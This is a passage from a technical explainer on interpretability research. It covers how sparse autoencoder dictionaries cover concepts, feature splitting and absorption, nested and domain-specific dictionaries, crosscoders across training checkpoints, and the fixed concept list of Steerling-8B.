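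How finely the map divides a subject would depend on the size of the model instead of the size of a dictionary. In Cammarata's image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger networks had neurons for particular kinds. Some concepts might have no neuron of their own. Changing a fact in a model usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent related concepts, but none of them has to represent the fact by itself. "Asthma" could be a pattern across neurons for breathing, chronic illness and medication. To place it on the map, a researcher would then have to add up those neurons' output vectors, which means working with directions again.

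Concept vectors would be the least affected, because they don't depend on what the model's basic units are. The emotion map of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be the same whether neurons or learned features turn out to be the better units.

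## How incomplete maps are measured and extended

A model's neurons can all be listed, but a dictionary of learned features doesn't show which concepts it is missing. To find the gaps, researchers need a list of concepts from another source and a way to check whether the dictionary covers each one.

Templeton and colleagues ran short phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through Claude 3 Sonnet and took the five features most active on the last token of each. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" failed, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" was just enough to pass.

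Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, leaving roughly 13 without one. The true gap may be smaller, because the test also counted a borough as missing if its feature ranked below fifth or if the feature's description was too general.

### How common a concept has to be

The researchers then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features.

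| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | One divided by the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 mention per million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 mention per 12 million tokens |

The threshold of one mention per 12 million tokens is about 83 per billion. A concept mentioned 200 times per billion tokens probably has a feature in the largest dictionary, but one mentioned once per billion is about 83 times too rare. By this rule, including it would take about a billion alive features, or nearly 3 billion in all if 65% were still dead. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data must also grow 83-fold. Training compute rises with the product of dictionary size and data, so it would be roughly 7,000 times higher.

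Michaud and colleagues offer a simple reason why frequency matters so much. Suppose that leaving a concept out adds 1 to the loss each time the concept appears, while including it adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. A feature for a concept with frequency $p$ then lowers the loss by $p(1-\lambda)$ per token on average, so a dictionary with $N$ features has the lowest loss when they represent the $N$ most common concepts. They assume that each concept needs only one feature, which may not be true of curved concepts such as dates.

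A model can represent a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The information may also be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which was up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet. A borough without a feature is missing from a map of features, but researchers could still compute a concept vector for it from labelled text.

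### More detail or new territory

Larger dictionaries fill some of the gaps, but many of their extra features cover subjects that smaller dictionaries already covered. The "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, in which several more specific features replace one. The larger dictionaries did fill a gap with their earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, since even the closest features in the smallest dictionary had nothing to do with earthquakes.

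Splitting a feature can reduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Suppose texts about the city's transport have the activation (3, 4, 1) and texts about its restaurants have (3, 4, −1). A single feature along (3, 4, 0) leaves a squared error of 1 on each text. Two features, one along each activation, leave no error, and each text still activates only one of them. The cosine between the two features is 24/26, or about 0.92, so a map would show two nearby points where the smaller dictionary had one.

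Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a method they call stitching to distinguish features that capture new information from those that add detail to what a smaller dictionary already captures. They added a feature from a larger dictionary to the smaller one and checked whether the smaller dictionary then reconstructed activations better.

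For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4, 2) and the small dictionary has only a "disease" feature along (0.6, 0.8, 0), active at strength 5. The rebuilt activation is (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 4. Adding a "question" feature along (0, 0, 1) at strength 2 reduces the error to 0, so this feature is new. Adding a second, nearly identical disease feature instead counts the disease twice, so the rebuilt activation becomes (6, 8, 0) and the error rises to 29. The second disease feature is useful only if it replaces the first.

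Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, adding a feature usually helped if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of these was active on "make sure", and its cosine similarity with its nearest counterparts was only about 0.3. The other 879 mostly covered what the smaller dictionary already represented. Adding the new features and then swapping the overlapping groups improved the reconstruction on average as the dictionary grew from 768 features to 12,288.

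### Taking features apart

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones, which splitting can't explain. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active. The training penalty favours the nine combined features because fewer are active at once, even though "blue square" is not a new concept.

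To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. It used about four of its 2,304 features to rebuild each of 49,152 decoder vectors from a GPT-2 dictionary. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The vector for Android, the operating system, broke down into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

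GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the parts of a feature and had to pick that feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance among the decoder vectors, so "Einstein" may include something its parts lack. The breakdown also doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles "Einstein" from these parts. Concepts that appear in similar texts tend to have similar directions, and a second autoencoder would find whatever directions the members of a neighbourhood share, regardless of how the model uses them.

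Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right. Small dictionaries leave out concepts, and large ones include combinations of concepts that could be divided further. They advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. They studied only GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2b, using dictionaries much smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Nested dictionaries

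One way to avoid choosing a size is to train several at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put dictionaries inside one another like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, on Gemma-2-2b, the full dictionary had 65,536 features. The first 2,048 also had to rebuild the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors at every size $m$:

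$$\sum_m \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i \le m} f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Nested dictionaries discourage feature absorption. Suppose an asthma text has the activation (3, 4, 1). In an ordinary dictionary, an "asthma" feature can rebuild this activation alone, so "disease" can stay inactive. In a nested dictionary, "disease" might be in the smallest dictionary and "asthma" only in a larger one. If "disease" is inactive, the smallest dictionary rebuilds nothing and has a squared error of 26. If "disease" is active at strength 5 along (0.6, 0.8, 0), the error is 1.

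Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption with features for the first letter of a word, which are easy to check. With about 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 in the nested dictionary and 0.49 in an ordinary one. The nested dictionary also needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the ordinary one. But it explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

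Nesting also changes the map by making neighbouring features less alike, with a considerably lower average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour. In a test on artificial data with a known hierarchy, the ordinary autoencoder gave general and specific features similar directions, while the nested one recovered directions close to the true ones.

Holland and colleagues used nested dictionaries for their disease map, but nesting doesn't make a map repeatable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a nested dictionary may still learn different features in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

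### Dictionaries for one subject

If frequency decides which concepts get features, researchers can also capture a rare concept by training the dictionary on text where it is more common. Suppose a disease comes up once in 10 million tokens of general text but once in 10,000 tokens of medical text. By the frequency rule, a dictionary trained on general text would need about 10 million alive features to include the disease, while one trained on medical text would need only about 10,000.

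O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for two Gemma-2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than public ones trained on general text, and included features for infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the inner ear and fractures of the femur. The researchers also list features from a general dictionary, again with medical examples, including ones for "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

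Another test used a linear formula to predict each dictionary's error, the part of the activation it failed to rebuild, from the activation itself. If the formula predicts the error well, the error still contains simple structure that more features could have captured. Less of this structure remained in the specialist dictionaries' errors.

The researchers conclude from this that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires, but they didn't check the features against a list of diseases, as Templeton and colleagues did with London boroughs. About 94% of the training text came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the dictionary may cover the medicine in exams better than the medicine in hospital notes. A dictionary trained only on medical text is also unlikely to show which non-medical concepts, such as air pollution or sport, lie near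 asthma.

### The case for a right list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, challenge the conclusion that no list of features is the right one. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model represents every text as a sum of at most $K$ directions, called atoms, from a fixed list of $M$. They prove that if the atoms appear in varied enough combinations and strengths, no other list can describe every text exactly with fewer than $K$ features at a time. A list shorter than $M$ needs at least $2K$ features for some texts.

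A single "blue square" feature works if blue and square always have the same strength. If one picture is strongly blue and faintly square and another is the reverse, a single direction can't rebuild both without error, so separate features for colour and shape become worthwhile.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, so Peng and colleagues also prove what a small one will find. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of atom $i$ and $T(m)$ the total frequency of all the atoms rarer than the $m$-th most common. A good enough dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

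$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, $T(m)$ is proportional to about $1/m$, so with $C$ at 1 a dictionary of 10,000 features is certain to contain only about the 100 most common atoms. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

The theory predicts that features in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. Tests of this prediction used two embedding models and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

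The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues found examples among features for the first letters of a text. In the dictionary of 512 features, the "a" feature was active on 88% of texts starting with "ap". At 2,048 features, this fell to 34%, because a separate "ap" feature had taken over most of the rest. In the largest dictionaries, a general "a" feature returned.

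The loss disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too low a limit on active features. This would also reconcile the theory with much of what Leask and colleagues found. Their GPT-2 dictionaries of every size had about 35 to 44 active features per token, so Leask and colleagues didn't test whether the combined features would separate under a higher limit.

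This evidence comes from embedding models, which summarise a whole text in one vector, and features inside a chat model may behave differently. A feature that reappears at every size can still be a combination of simpler features, if that combination is useful each time.

Peng and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries learn "molecules", mixtures of several atoms. For example, one feature in a dictionary of 4,096 was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had a separate feature for each. The researchers suggest that clusters of related directions also result from this mixing and would disappear in a large enough dictionary, though they present this as a sketch. The clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary of 34 million features are evidence against this idea, unless even that dictionary was too small. If the model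 itself places related concepts close together, as the co-occurrence theory implies, the clusters should remain at any dictionary size.

### Following features through training

An ordinary dictionary describes one layer of one model at one point in its training. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, extends the method to several layers or models at once. It has a single set of features, but each source has its own encoder weights and its own decoder vectors. If $x_c$ is the activation from source $c$, the strengths of the features and the rebuilt activations are

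$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_c$$

The training penalty increases with the length of a feature's decoder vector in each source, which pushes the length towards zero wherever the feature isn't needed. Suppose a feature's vector has length 3 in an early version of a model and length 1 in a later one. The later version's share of the total length is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, so the feature belongs mostly to the early version. A share near 0.5 means both versions have it. The penalty can also shrink a weak but real vector to zero, so a feature that seems to belong to one version may exist in both.

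Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this method to saved copies, or checkpoints, of three small language models to find which features help a model match a verb to its subject. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would favour the wrong verb at each checkpoint, then divided each effect by the total across checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after the model had trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered most at the first checkpoint, little at the second, and more again at the third.

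Early in training, many of the important features detected pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". Later ones detected whole classes, such as prepositions and plural nouns for people. Pythia did the task about equally well at the 4-billion-token and 286-billion-token checkpoints, and most of the important features were shared between them. But a good number mattered almost entirely at one of the two, so the features kept changing after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

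Early in the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model, many features worked in only one language. By the last checkpoint, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important features, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation.

This analysis covers at most 100 features per comparison, all chosen because they matter for grammar, so it doesn't give a survival rate for a whole map. A feature that survives can also move, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes following its decoder vector as a model learns one task after another. To see whether neighbourhoods also survive, researchers could compute the cosine similarities between features at each checkpoint and compare the tables, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

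### Labels written by language models

Nobody can read through 12 million features, so language models now write most of the labels. In a typical procedure, O'Neill and colleagues sampled passages at every level of a feature's activity, so that the label would not describe only the extreme cases, and marked the tokens that activated it most. They also listed the words the feature makes more likely, and a language model then wrote a description.

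The researchers tested the descriptions in two ways. In the first, a language model used a feature's description to predict which new passages would activate that feature. In the second, an embedding model scored how similar each passage was to the description, and the researchers checked whether the passages that activated the feature scored higher.

A label's score measures how well it predicts the feature's activity, not how informative the feature is. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the label for "taste sensations" in the medical dictionary scored 0.94, while the labels for "often" and for forms of "get" in the general dictionary scored 0.98 and 0.99. A map could therefore have high-scoring labels throughout and still contain little information about medicine.

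Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure whether a feature is active on all the text that fits its label. Their automated scoring started from passages that activated the feature, so it missed relevant passages that didn't. Absorption makes such gaps especially likely in general features such as "disease".

### Concept lists fixed before training

Researchers who train their own model can choose the concepts first. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this for Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The company Guide Labs described the model in August 2026.

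To make the list, they split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with words and phrases. This gave about 14 million different tags, which they sorted into 80,000 clusters. They discarded roughly 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged nearly identical concepts. The final list has 33,732 concepts, about 8% of them medical. They then trained a classifier to mark which of these concepts appear in each passage of the model's training text.

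Steerling-8B is built to make its predictions partly through these concepts. Just before it outputs a word, it splits its activation into three parts: a weighted sum of vectors for the listed concepts, a weighted sum of vectors for unnamed concepts that it learns by itself, and a remainder. The score for each word is the sum of the contributions from the three parts. If the score for "inhaler" is 3, 1.5 might come from "asthma", 0.5 from "medication", 0.7 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. This breakdown is exact, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activation.

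Such a list could easily contain fluent names for meaningless clusters, so the researchers tested 100 concepts on people. They showed each person the words most strongly associated with a concept, without its name. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, other people then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The model's names were therefore about as good as those people wrote, but in nearly half of the responses people did not judge that the words formed a recognisable concept.

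The loss in ability was modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

A fixed list solves some of the problems of learned dictionaries. Every concept has a name and a vector from the start, so two training runs can share the same reference points without anyone having to match features afterwards. But the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had about 350 times as many alive features as the list has entries, and anything the list lacks has to go into the unnamed concepts or the remainder. Merging near-duplicates also limits how fine a neighbourhood can be. If two closely related diseases share an entry, a map of the listed concepts can't show them as neighbours.
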